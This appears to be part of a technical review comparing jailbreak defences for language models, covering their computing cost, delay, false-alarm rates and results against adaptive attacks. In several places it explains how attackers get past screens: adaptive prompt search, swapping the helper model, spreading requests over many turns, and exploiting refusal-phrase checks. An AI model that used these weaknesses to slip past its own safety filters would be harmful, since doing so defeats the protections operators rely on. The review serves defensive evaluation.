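P(harmful answer) = P(user attacks) × P(model complies, given an attack)

The simulation mainly measures the model's vulnerability at that point in the conversation. The user's own messages help raise the running total, but a weakness in the model can then raise it enough to trigger an alarm. Refusing service to the user because of that weakness seems unfair, although the weakness may be a good reason to check the next answer more carefully.

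False alarms will also greatly outnumber correct ones if attacks are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 conversations are attacks, SafeDream's false positive rates in testing imply that it would flag roughly 660 to 800 harmless conversations and at most ten attacks. The real number of false alarms might be lower because most everyday conversations don't share a topic with an attack. Even so, the test rates are more than a hundred times the 0.05% of exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged on real traffic.

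The argument for blocking early is that an attack may already be under way. When an attacker spreads a harmful request over many messages, the messages already sent are evidence, and an operator who waits for an openly harmful one may act too late. Partial answers can also be useful to an attacker. These are good reasons to consider the whole conversation, but an operator can do that without predicting the next message.

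An early block is also usually unnecessary for preventing the harmful answer, because SafeDream checks the conversation after each user message and before the model replies. An alarm on the turn that would produce the harmful answer, a lead of zero, is soon enough. A longer lead provides a margin for error, since some alarms can come late even when the average is early, but it also means acting on less evidence.

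An operator could instead use a forecast to decide how closely to check a conversation, as Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system does with its first stage. If the forecast risk is high, the operator could run a stronger classifier on the next exchange, withhold tools or, as SCOPE does, choose a more cautious reply. The system would refuse only when an actual request or draft answer justified refusal. A harmless user might then notice a short delay or a more guarded answer.

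Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that moderators could misuse their forecasting method for censorship. Such misuse would be hard to detect from the operator's records, because after an early block nobody learns what the user would have written. An operator who blocks early could let a random sample of flagged conversations continue behind a strong output filter and count how many turn out to be harmless.

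## Computing cost and delay

Screening adds work to every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. The operator pays for the extra computation, and the user may have to wait longer. Computation and delay should be reported separately because one can rise without the other. For example, generating ten guesses at once on ten processors takes ten times the computation of a single guess but about the same time.

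*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of combined defences, defines extra delay as ΔT = T′ − T, where T′ and T are the average response times with and without the defence. It measures memory separately, as the total number of parameters in the screening models. An auxiliary model takes up memory even when it is idle.

### How many model calls each design adds

The table counts the extra calls for a harmless request that passes every check. It leaves out the call that writes the answer.

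| Design | Extra model calls | When they run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained input filter | 1 | Before the answer or alongside it |
| SelfDefend | 1 | Alongside the answer |
| Intention Analysis | 1 | Before the answer |
| Backtranslation | 2, plus a likelihood check | After the draft answer |
| AutoDefense | 1 or 3 | After the draft answer |
| DoubtProbe | 4 | Alongside the answer |
| SAID, with n segments and k intents | n + k | Before the answer |
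| Vote over N guessed prompts | 2N + 1 | One before the answer, the rest after it |

SAID needs two extra calls for a short prompt with one intent. For a 10,000-token document with one intent in each 500-token segment, it needs 40 calls. A vote over ten guesses needs 21 calls, but the system can generate the guesses in parallel and then filter them in parallel, so the user waits for only three extra steps.

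The number of calls is a rough guide to cost, because some calls are much longer than others and some use a smaller model. A better estimate is

C = Σᵢ (aᵢrᵢ + bᵢwᵢ)

where call i reads rᵢ tokens and writes wᵢ tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the costs per token for the model it uses. Writing usually costs more than reading and takes longer, because a model can read a whole prompt at once but has to write one token at a time. SelfDefend's check is cheap for harmless prompts because the output is so short. Backtranslation's refusal test can be as long as the answer itself, while its likelihood check reads part of the draft and writes nothing.

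### Screening in sequence and in parallel

If the steps run one after another, the delays add up. For backtranslation, the total time is

T = t_draft + t_guess + t_likelihood + t_test

If the check needs only the prompt, the system can run it while the target model writes the answer. The total is then the time of the slower branch plus the time to release the answer:

T = max(t_answer, t_check) + t_release

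Parallel screening adds almost no delay to long answers but can add a lot to short ones. Suppose a check takes 4 seconds and an answer takes 10. The user waits 14 seconds if the two run in sequence and just over 10 if they run in parallel. For a one-word answer that takes 1 second, the user still waits 4 seconds with parallel screening.

DoubtProbe runs while the answer is being generated, but some of its steps must run in sequence. Both of its final checks use the reconstructed prompt, so neither can start until the summary and the reconstruction are finished. As published, SAID runs before the answer is generated, but its checks don't depend on the answer, so an operator could run the two in parallel.

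Screening a prompt in parallel with answering it would use more computation. When SAID blocks a prompt, the target model never starts on the answer. In a parallel system, the target model has already started, and that work is thrown away. Yin and colleagues limit the waste by stopping the answer as soon as DoubtProbe blocks the prompt. In the example above, each blocked request would waste 4 of the 10 seconds of writing. If the system blocks 2% of requests, it wastes an acceptable 0.8% of the computation spent on answers. The waste would matter much more during an automated attack that made up half the traffic.

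### Losing word-by-word display

Most chatbots show an answer as the model writes it, so a user can start reading within a second even if the full answer takes ten. A system that holds back the draft gives this up, because it can't take back words the user has already read.

How long the user waits depends on what the check reads. If it reads only the prompt, the system could show the text written so far once the prompt passes, after 4 seconds in the example, and then show the rest as it is written. DoubtProbe's published procedure instead waits for the complete answer. Backtranslation has to wait for the draft and then run its remaining steps, so the user sees nothing until they finish.

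An output filter can avoid most of this wait if it works token by token. Sharma and colleagues consider word-by-word display and a short wait for the first token necessary for a usable system, so their output filter checks the answer as it appears. The user may still read the beginning of a harmful answer before the filter reacts, and the system must then stop promptly. In their public test, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this error.

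### Published measurements

| Design | What the researchers measured | Result | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backtranslation | Seconds per MT-Bench prompt | 86.91, against 41.56 undefended | Vicuna-13B, one A6000 GPU, answers of up to 300 tokens |
| Backtranslation, refusal test stopped after 20 tokens | Same | 49.86, against 41.56 undefended | Same |
| SAID | Time per token, relative to no defence | 1.04 to 1.34 times | Four open models from 2023 |
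| Intention Analysis | Same | 1.96 to 2.40 times | Same |
| DoubtProbe | Time to the complete response | 5.0% longer | Qwen2.5-72B, in parallel, five prompts per scenario |
| SelfDefend | Same | 1.6% longer (direct), 6.7% longer (intent) | Same |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Estimated computation | 23.7% more | Sample of Claude.ai traffic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Estimated computation | About 1% more | Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |

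Backtranslation roughly doubled the time per prompt. Most of the increase came from the refusal test, since stopping the test after 20 tokens cut the extra time from 45 seconds to 8. On GCG attack prompts, the early stop lowered the defence success rate from 98% to 96%, a difference of one request out of 50. Wang and colleagues note that the early stop depends on the target model refusing in its first few tokens. It would need changes for a model that reasons at length before it answers, because the first 20 tokens might not show whether the model will refuse.

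The absolute times are out of date. An undefended answer of at most 300 tokens took over 40 seconds, so the model generated at most about seven tokens a second, and current services are much faster. The ratios are probably a better guide, provided the target and auxiliary models are still similar in size.

DoubtProbe's 5% added delay comes from a small test. Yin and colleagues timed five harmless and five harmful prompts, three times each, and reported one combined figure per method. SelfDefend's intent check added more delay with one call than DoubtProbe did with four, so differences of a few percentage points may well be noise. The test also handled only one request at a time. On a busy server, the four screening calls would share hardware with other users' requests, and the delay could be longer. The 5% also excludes the loss of word-by-word display, because they timed the complete response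 both with and without the defence.

The 23.7% for Constitutional Classifiers is an estimate of added computing cost, not delay. Sharma and colleagues applied estimated costs per token to a random sample of real traffic, and assumed an efficient implementation that reuses earlier computation where possible. They lowered the cost by building the filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they were protecting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Filters made by prompting Sonnet, without further training, all cost more.

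### Why the figures don't give a ranking

The table is weak evidence for ranking DoubtProbe near the top and backtranslation at the bottom, because the same defence can get very different results in different tests. SmoothLLM took 1.6 times as long as no defence on GCG prompts and 3.1 times as long on MT-Bench in tests by Wang and colleagues, but 14 times as long in tests by Yin and colleagues.

The delay from paraphrasing varied just as much. On MT-Bench, responses took 1.1 times as long with paraphrasing as with no defence, while Chen and colleagues, who designed SAID, measured 1.4 to 3.0 times the undefended time per token on three models. On GCG prompts, paraphrasing reduced the time from 53.84 seconds to 31.69, probably because Vicuna refused many of the paraphrased attacks, and a refusal is much shorter than a harmful answer. Wrongly refusing harmless prompts can also make a defence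 look fast.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by dividing the time by the number of tokens, though they acknowledge that short refusals can still distort the result. The length of ordinary answers matters too. If screening takes a fixed time t_screen and the target model writes n tokens at t_token seconds each, the ratio is

1 + t_screen / (n × t_token)

If screening takes 2 seconds and generating each token takes 0.03 seconds, the ratio of response time with screening to response time without it is 1.22 for a 300-token answer and 2.33 for a 50-token one, even though the defence does the same work in both cases. Differences in answer length may partly explain why SAID's ratio was 1.04 on Llama-2-7B but 1.32 on Vicuna-7B.

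Delays are also harder to compare when some filters run on outside services. Yin and colleagues ran DoubtProbe on their own server but reached three versions of Llama Guard through a commercial API. The Llama Guard filters added between 33% and 50% to the response time, but an unknown part of that was network delay and waiting at the provider.

The most trustworthy comparison in the table is between SAID and Intention Analysis, because the same team ran both on the same four models. Intention Analysis was clearly slower on all four. To compare most other pairs, an operator would have to run both designs on the same hardware with the same prompts and record the time to the first word as well as the total time.

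### Training costs and cheaper checks

Some designs also cost a lot before the first request arrives. Yerram and colleagues pretrained their time-reversed models for two weeks on two pods (large clusters) of Google's TPU v5e chips, then fine-tuned them for a day on one pod. A company with billions of requests could spread this cost across them, but a small operator probably couldn't justify it. Using an ordinary model to guess the question from the answer avoids the expense.

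Constitutional Classifiers++, by contrast, adds only about 1% extra computation, according to an Anthropic estimate reported in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models. The first check, a simple classifier called a linear probe, adds very little work because it reads activations that the target model already computes. The system sends only flagged exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier.

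The drop from 23.7% to 1% probably overstates the improvement. Claude Opus 4.0 costs more to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the same amount of screening would be a smaller share of the total cost. Only operators who can read the target model's activations can use the probe, which rules out anyone using a closed model through an API.

*Exstill* describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where small, fast classifiers select what a slower reasoning model should assess. The reasoning model sometimes runs asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for it, but the check may finish too late to stop the answer it is assessing.

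### A cheap first filter before an expensive check

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of running a check that needs little computation before one that needs more to a 2001 object-detection system, which quickly rejected most of an image and concentrated its computation on the rest. It also cites recent work in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more computation than the probe alone. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applied the idea within a single probe, adding more complex calculations only while the result was uncertain. This often matched the full probe's accuracy with slightly more computation than the simplest version needed.

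Reconstruction is a natural candidate for the expensive step. If the first filter costs c₁ per request and sends a share q of the traffic to a reconstruction step that costs c₂, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂

One GPU did all the local work in the backtranslation test, so its timings can stand in for computation. If an ordinary answer counts as 1, they give a rough value for c₂ of 1.09 with the full refusal test. If the first filter uses 0.01 and sends on 5% of requests, the average extra computation is 0.01 + 0.05 × 1.09, or about 6.5% of an answer, compared with 109% without that filter. The requests sent on take about twice as long as usual, and the rest have almost no added delay.

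Sending fewer requests to the reconstruction step saves computing but misses more attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks, and the reconstruction step stops 90% of the attacks it receives. If the first filter sends on 5% of the traffic, including 80 of the attacks, the reconstruction step stops 72. If the filter sends on 10%, including 90 of the attacks, the reconstruction step stops 81.

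| Requests sent to reconstruction | Extra computation, in ordinary answers | Attacks stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 645 | 72 |
| 10% | 1,190 | 81 |
| All, with no first filter | 10,900 | 90 |

With 5% checked, the system misses 28 attacks, compared with 10 when everything is checked. The first filter never passes 20 of those 28 to the reconstruction step, so even a perfect reconstruction step couldn't catch them. Going from 5% to 10% stops nine more attacks and takes as much extra computation as generating 545 answers, or about 61 answers per attack. Checking everything stops another nine, at nearly 1,100 answers per attack. That might be too much computation for a service worried about petty fraud but well worth it for one worried about biological weapons.

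Reducing the computation in the reconstruction step may be better than skipping the step. If the refusal test stops after 20 tokens, c₂ falls to about 0.2, and checking all 10,000 requests takes about as much computation as generating 2,000 answers. That is less than twice the computation of the 10% option, and the shortened check would stop nearly as many attacks as the full check if the small loss in the GCG test is typical.

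The choice of first filter matters as much as the share of prompts it sends on for reconstruction. A low-compute filter that reads only the prompt will tend to miss well-disguised requests, which reconstruction is supposed to catch. A probe that also reads activations while the target model writes its answer looks more promising, at least for disguises other than code, because Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm often reappear early in the answer.

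## False alarms, missed attacks and attackers who adapt

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a screen flags 95% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. In a million prompts, it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and misses 50. It also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Even with a false positive rate of only 2%, about 21 in every 22 alarms are therefore false.

In general, if a share π of prompts is harmful, and the screen flags a share c of those and a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are correct is

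πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

With c at 95% and f at 2%, the result depends almost entirely on how common attacks are.

| Harmful prompts | Correct alarms per million prompts | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 10,000 | 97.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
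| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% |

Nearly all of this screen's alarms will be correct in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but nearly all will probably be false on a public chatbot, where harmful prompts are much rarer.

If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the false positive rate has to be about 0.095% for half the alarms to be correct. Most published tests are too small to confirm a rate that low. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and the DoubtProbe tests used 1,580. Of the systems described so far, the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ comes closest, since it flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic.

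False alarms also add up for each person. At a false alarm rate of 2% per prompt, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts has a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. In practice the errors probably cluster, so a nurse or a crime novelist gets many and most people get none.

### Refuse, ask or check again

If the operator refuses every flagged prompt, it turns away 19,980 harmless requests to stop 950 harmful ones. The screen prevents fewer than 950 harmful answers, because the target model would have refused many of those requests anyway. If the model would have answered a quarter of them, the screen prevents about 238 harmful answers and wrongly refuses about 84 harmless requests for each one. That may be acceptable for a service worried about biological weapons, but hardly for one worried about mildly offensive text.

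Asking the user what the request is for means an honest person has to send one extra message, and a dishonest person can lie. It therefore suits ambiguous requests where a mistake would do little damage.

A second check can be slow and expensive because it only runs on the 2.1% of prompts that the first one flags. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. The table compares these options per million prompts, assuming that 90% of harmless users and 50% of attackers give a satisfactory answer when questioned, and that the second check confirms 90% of the correct alarms.

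| Response to an alarm | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 19,980 | 950 |
| Ask a question | 1,998 | 475 |
| Second check that confirms 5% of false alarms | 999 | 855 |
| Second check that confirms 40% of false alarms | 7,992 | 855 |

The last row shows what an operator might get by using the same model for both checks, since a model that wrongly flags a harmless prompt in one check may well flag it in the other. DoubtProbe's two checks seemed to share many of their mistakes in this way.

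Human review is also more practical after a second check. At two minutes a case, reviewing every alarm from the first check would take about 700 hours per million prompts. Reviewing only the cases that the better second check confirms would take about 62 hours.

### One test of many defences

To compare methods, it helps to run them on the same prompts. Yin and colleagues did this in June 2026 with DoubtProbe and eleven versions of nine existing defences, all protecting Qwen2.5-72B. These are the main results:

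| Defence | Attack success, mean of nine sets | Ordinary instructions blocked | Suspicious-looking questions blocked | Mean false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Goal Prioritization | 6.0% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| RAIN | 8.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| SelfDefend, intent instruction | 8.7% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
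| Llama Guard 4 | 8.8% | 10.3% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2.6% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 59.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.4% | 95.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |

(Goal Prioritization tells the target model to put safety before helpfulness. RAIN makes it evaluate its own text while writing and go back if the text looks harmful.)

DoubtProbe has the best balance of the two error rates here, but RAIN blocks fewer harmless prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful and these averages hold on real traffic, DoubtProbe prevents about 50 more harmful answers per million prompts than RAIN but refuses about 8,000 more harmless requests. That is about 160 more refusals for each additional harmful answer prevented, so many operators might reasonably choose RAIN.

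The average attack success rate is a poor guide to how hard the test was. In five of the nine sets, Qwen gave harmful answers to 8% or less of the prompts without any defence, so a defence that did nothing would look good on most of the sets. Most of the room for improvement was in three sets, where undefended attack success was 83% for the random-search prompts, 45% for PAIR and 43% for DAN. DoubtProbe and RAIN both stopped all the random-search prompts. On DAN, attack success was 24.9% with DoubtProbe, 32.8% with Llama Guard 4 and 37.4% with SelfDefend.

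Yin and colleagues both designed DoubtProbe and ran the test, so results for the rival methods from elsewhere are a useful check. SelfDefend's designers reported that its intent instruction flagged under 1% of ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Yin and colleagues measured 5.3% with Qwen. The change of model may explain the difference, since SelfDefend's instructions were new to Qwen, whereas Yin and colleagues could develop DoubtProbe's instructions on it. DoubtProbe's own false positive rate also rose when they moved it to Llama-3.1-70B. They didn't rerun the rival methods on Llama, so it's unclear whether DoubtProbe would have kept its lead.

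Some of the other figures are hard to believe. Llama Guard 3, which is not in the table, blocked 83% of ordinary instructions. An operator would notice within minutes if a moderation filter did that, so the figure seems more likely to come from a fault in the set-up, such as counting unreadable output as a block, than from a real error rate. Yin and colleagues do not explain it.

### What an independent test adds

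Hong and colleagues designed none of the main defences they tested. They tested backtranslation and SmoothLLM, but not DoubtProbe or SelfDefend. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Defence | Target models | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Multiple-choice accuracy | Refusals on open-ended tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backtranslation | Six hosted | 26.5% | 4.6% | −78.5 | +2.6 |
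| JailGuard | Six hosted | 26.6% | 16.5% | −18.2 | +26.4 |
| SmoothLLM | Six hosted | 26.5% | 22.8% | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| Backtranslation | Five open | 37.9% | 10.3% | −58.7 | +4.2 |
| PrimeGuard | Five open | 37.9% | 6.9% | −4.0 | +2.3 |
| SmoothLLM | Five open | 37.9% | 30.5% | +1.4 | +3.1 |

(JailGuard compares the model's answers to several altered copies of a prompt. PrimeGuard assesses the intent and risk of a prompt and handles it accordingly.)

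SmoothLLM caused almost no extra refusals and gave little protection, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. Its behaviour depends on how many characters it changes, how many copies it makes and how it recognises a refusal, so the two teams may have tested different defences under the same name. Hong and colleagues argue that a result applies only to the combination of model, attack, defence, prompts and judge tested, and this disagreement is good evidence for their view.

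PrimeGuard's result is the most encouraging for screening by intent. It had the lowest attack success rate of the defences in the table on the open models, and it caused few extra refusals. But scores for following detailed instructions fell by 10 to 12 points. A test that counts only refusals, like the one by Yin and colleagues, would miss most of this damage. (The huge losses with backtranslation probably come from a variant that returns the answer to the guessed prompt.)

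Independent testers' choices can make a defence look bad or misleadingly good. On the hosted models, a simple output filter had the lowest attack success rate in the study, 2.7%. By default, this filter replaces any answer in which it finds no refusal phrase, including most helpful answers. This explains its low rate, which is not evidence about output filtering in general.

### Tests in which the attacker could react

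The DoubtProbe results above come from fixed prompts, not adaptive attacks. Wang, Bai and colleagues used PAIR to develop prompts against the undefended model and against the defended system, with up to 60 prompts for each of 50 harmful requests. Each pair of figures gives the defence success rate against these two sets of prompts, in that order.

| Defence | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-13B |
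| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backtranslation | 88% → 76% | 98% → 94% | 94% → 56% |
| Paraphrasing | 78% → 64% | 90% → 54% | 80% → 4% |
| SmoothLLM | 70% → 28% | 98% → 82% | 76% → 2% |
| Response check | 66% → 46% | 82% → 68% | 32% → 6% |
| One demonstration before the prompt | 98% → 80% | 96% → 78% | 70% → 12% |

With no defence, the rates were 36%, 64% and 8%. These are the right baselines for the second number in each pair, because PAIR could also react to the undefended model. Backtranslation still helped on all three models. On Vicuna, it cut attack success from 92% to 44%, far less than the cut from 92% to 6% measured with fixed prompts. Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM gave Vicuna no measurable protection.

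Results on fixed prompts also poorly predicted which defence would hold up when the attacker could adapt. On Llama-2, SmoothLLM and backtranslation both scored 98% on fixed prompts, but SmoothLLM lost 16 points when PAIR could react to the defence, while backtranslation lost 4. On Vicuna, paraphrasing scored 14 points below backtranslation on fixed prompts and 52 points below it when PAIR could react.

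The 56% rate for backtranslation on Vicuna is based on 50 requests, so its 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 69%. All these rates also depend on the lenient judge.

Yin and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks on DoubtProbe with Qwen2.5-72B, using 100 harmful requests. LLM-Fuzzer succeeded on 4% of them, PAIR on 10% and AutoDAN on 22%. The average success rate on the fixed sets was 3.3%, but those sets cover a different group of attacks. PAIR's rate was 4.9% with fixed prompts (4 of 82) and 10% with adaptive ones (10 of 100), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AutoDAN result shows that an automated search could get past both of DoubtProbe's checks for about one request in five, but it doesn't show how much adaptation added, because AutoDAN has no counterpart in the fixed sets.

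The PAIR results for DoubtProbe and backtranslation aren't comparable either, because Yin and colleagues counted a harm rating of 9 as a successful attack, while Wang and colleagues counted it as a successful defence.

Hong and colleagues also ran every attack against the defended system, so their backtranslation figures partly reflect adaptive attacks. But many of these attacks submit a single rewritten prompt and don't adjust it to the system's response. The attacks that do search were brief. On the hosted models, the longest averaged about eight logged calls per request, and PAIR averaged one.

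All of these attackers were automated. An attacker limited to 60 prompts is a much weaker test than the human testers of Constitutional Classifiers, who sent hundreds of thousands of prompts.

### Why fixed prompts overstate reliability

A fixed prompt gets one attempt, whereas a real attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

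1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, the average for DoubtProbe, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 49% of the time. Real attempts are far from independent, because some requests fail however they are worded. In the backtranslation test on GPT-3.5-turbo, 12% of the fixed prompts worked. If each of 60 adaptive attempts had had an independent 12% chance, nearly every request would have succeeded, but only 24% did. Assuming independence therefore greatly overstates the risk from repeated attempts, though the rate for fixed prompts understates it.

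A fixed attack prompt was revised until it worked on some undefended model, without being selected for getting past a screen. It may rely on exact wording or a rigid format that almost any extra processing can break. A defence may therefore score well only because it differs from the model the prompt was written to attack. Prompts developed against the defended system remove this advantage.

Attackers can also switch the language model that helps write their prompts. Hong and colleagues ran one attack on Qwen3-8B four times, changing only this helper model. The attack success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. Different helpers succeeded on different requests, and at least one of the four succeeded on 88% overall. A benchmark that stores prompts from only one of these runs would greatly underestimate what an attacker could do by trying several helpers.

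Searching for prompts that work can help attackers even when the target model refuses most requests. The most effective attack on gpt-5.2 in the study was GPTFuzzer, which uses the model's responses to choose its next prompts. Its success rate reached 41.8%, while most of the fixed rewritings stayed near zero.

### Weaknesses the designs share

Backtranslation and SAID depend on the target model to refuse the plain request, so even a perfect reconstruction would not stop a disguised request that the model would answer if asked plainly. Updating the model can also weaken the screening. Developers often try to make a new model less quick to refuse, and if they succeed, the refusal test becomes more lenient even though the screening code hasn't changed. An operator would therefore have to repeat the safety tests after every change of target model. AutoDefense, DoubtProbe and the voting method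 avoid this problem by using a separate model to give the verdict, but that model must have good judgement.

Searching for refusal phrases is another weak point in both the defences and the tests. Hong and colleagues used a phrase list for one of their three judges, and it includes "is not", so an ordinary factual answer can count as a refusal. They used this judge only as a cross-check. RPO, a defence that adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, lowered attack success by 2.0 percentage points when scored with the phrase list, but raised it by 3.2 points when scored with their main judge, which assessed whether the answer was harmful.

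Phrase lists may also miss refusals by newer models. A model can respond to a dangerous request with general safety advice, without saying that it is sorry or unable to help. If it responds to a reconstructed prompt this way, the refusal test finds no listed phrase and releases the original draft. A classifier trained to recognise such responses should do better, but it requires another model call.

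Most of the designs judge one prompt or one answer at a time, so they can miss harm that a user spreads over several messages. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, conclude that such checks are structurally insufficient, because the purpose of some attacks is visible only in the whole conversation, or across several separate ones. An operator can give the auxiliary model the full conversation, but linking separate conversations requires keeping and comparing users' records, which reduces their privacy. The main comparisons don't measure this weakness. Hong and colleagues tested only single-turn attacks, and Yin and colleagues excluded images, retrieved documents and tools, which give an attacker other places to put part of a request.

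Finally, much of the evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. A newer target model refuses more disguised requests by itself, so the screen has fewer attacks to catch, and a newer auxiliary model should be better at identifying a prompt's purpose. But a newer target model can also follow disguises that would have confused an older one, and its harmful answers are likely to be more useful.

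The attackers in these tests are also out of date. Wang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both ran PAIR using Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model, to write the prompts. A stronger model might find weaknesses that Vicuna missed, but newer models aren't always more effective. In the four-way comparison by Hong and colleagues, the attack succeeded less often with gpt-5.2 as the helper than with Vicuna, partly because gpt-5.2 refused 14% of the requests.
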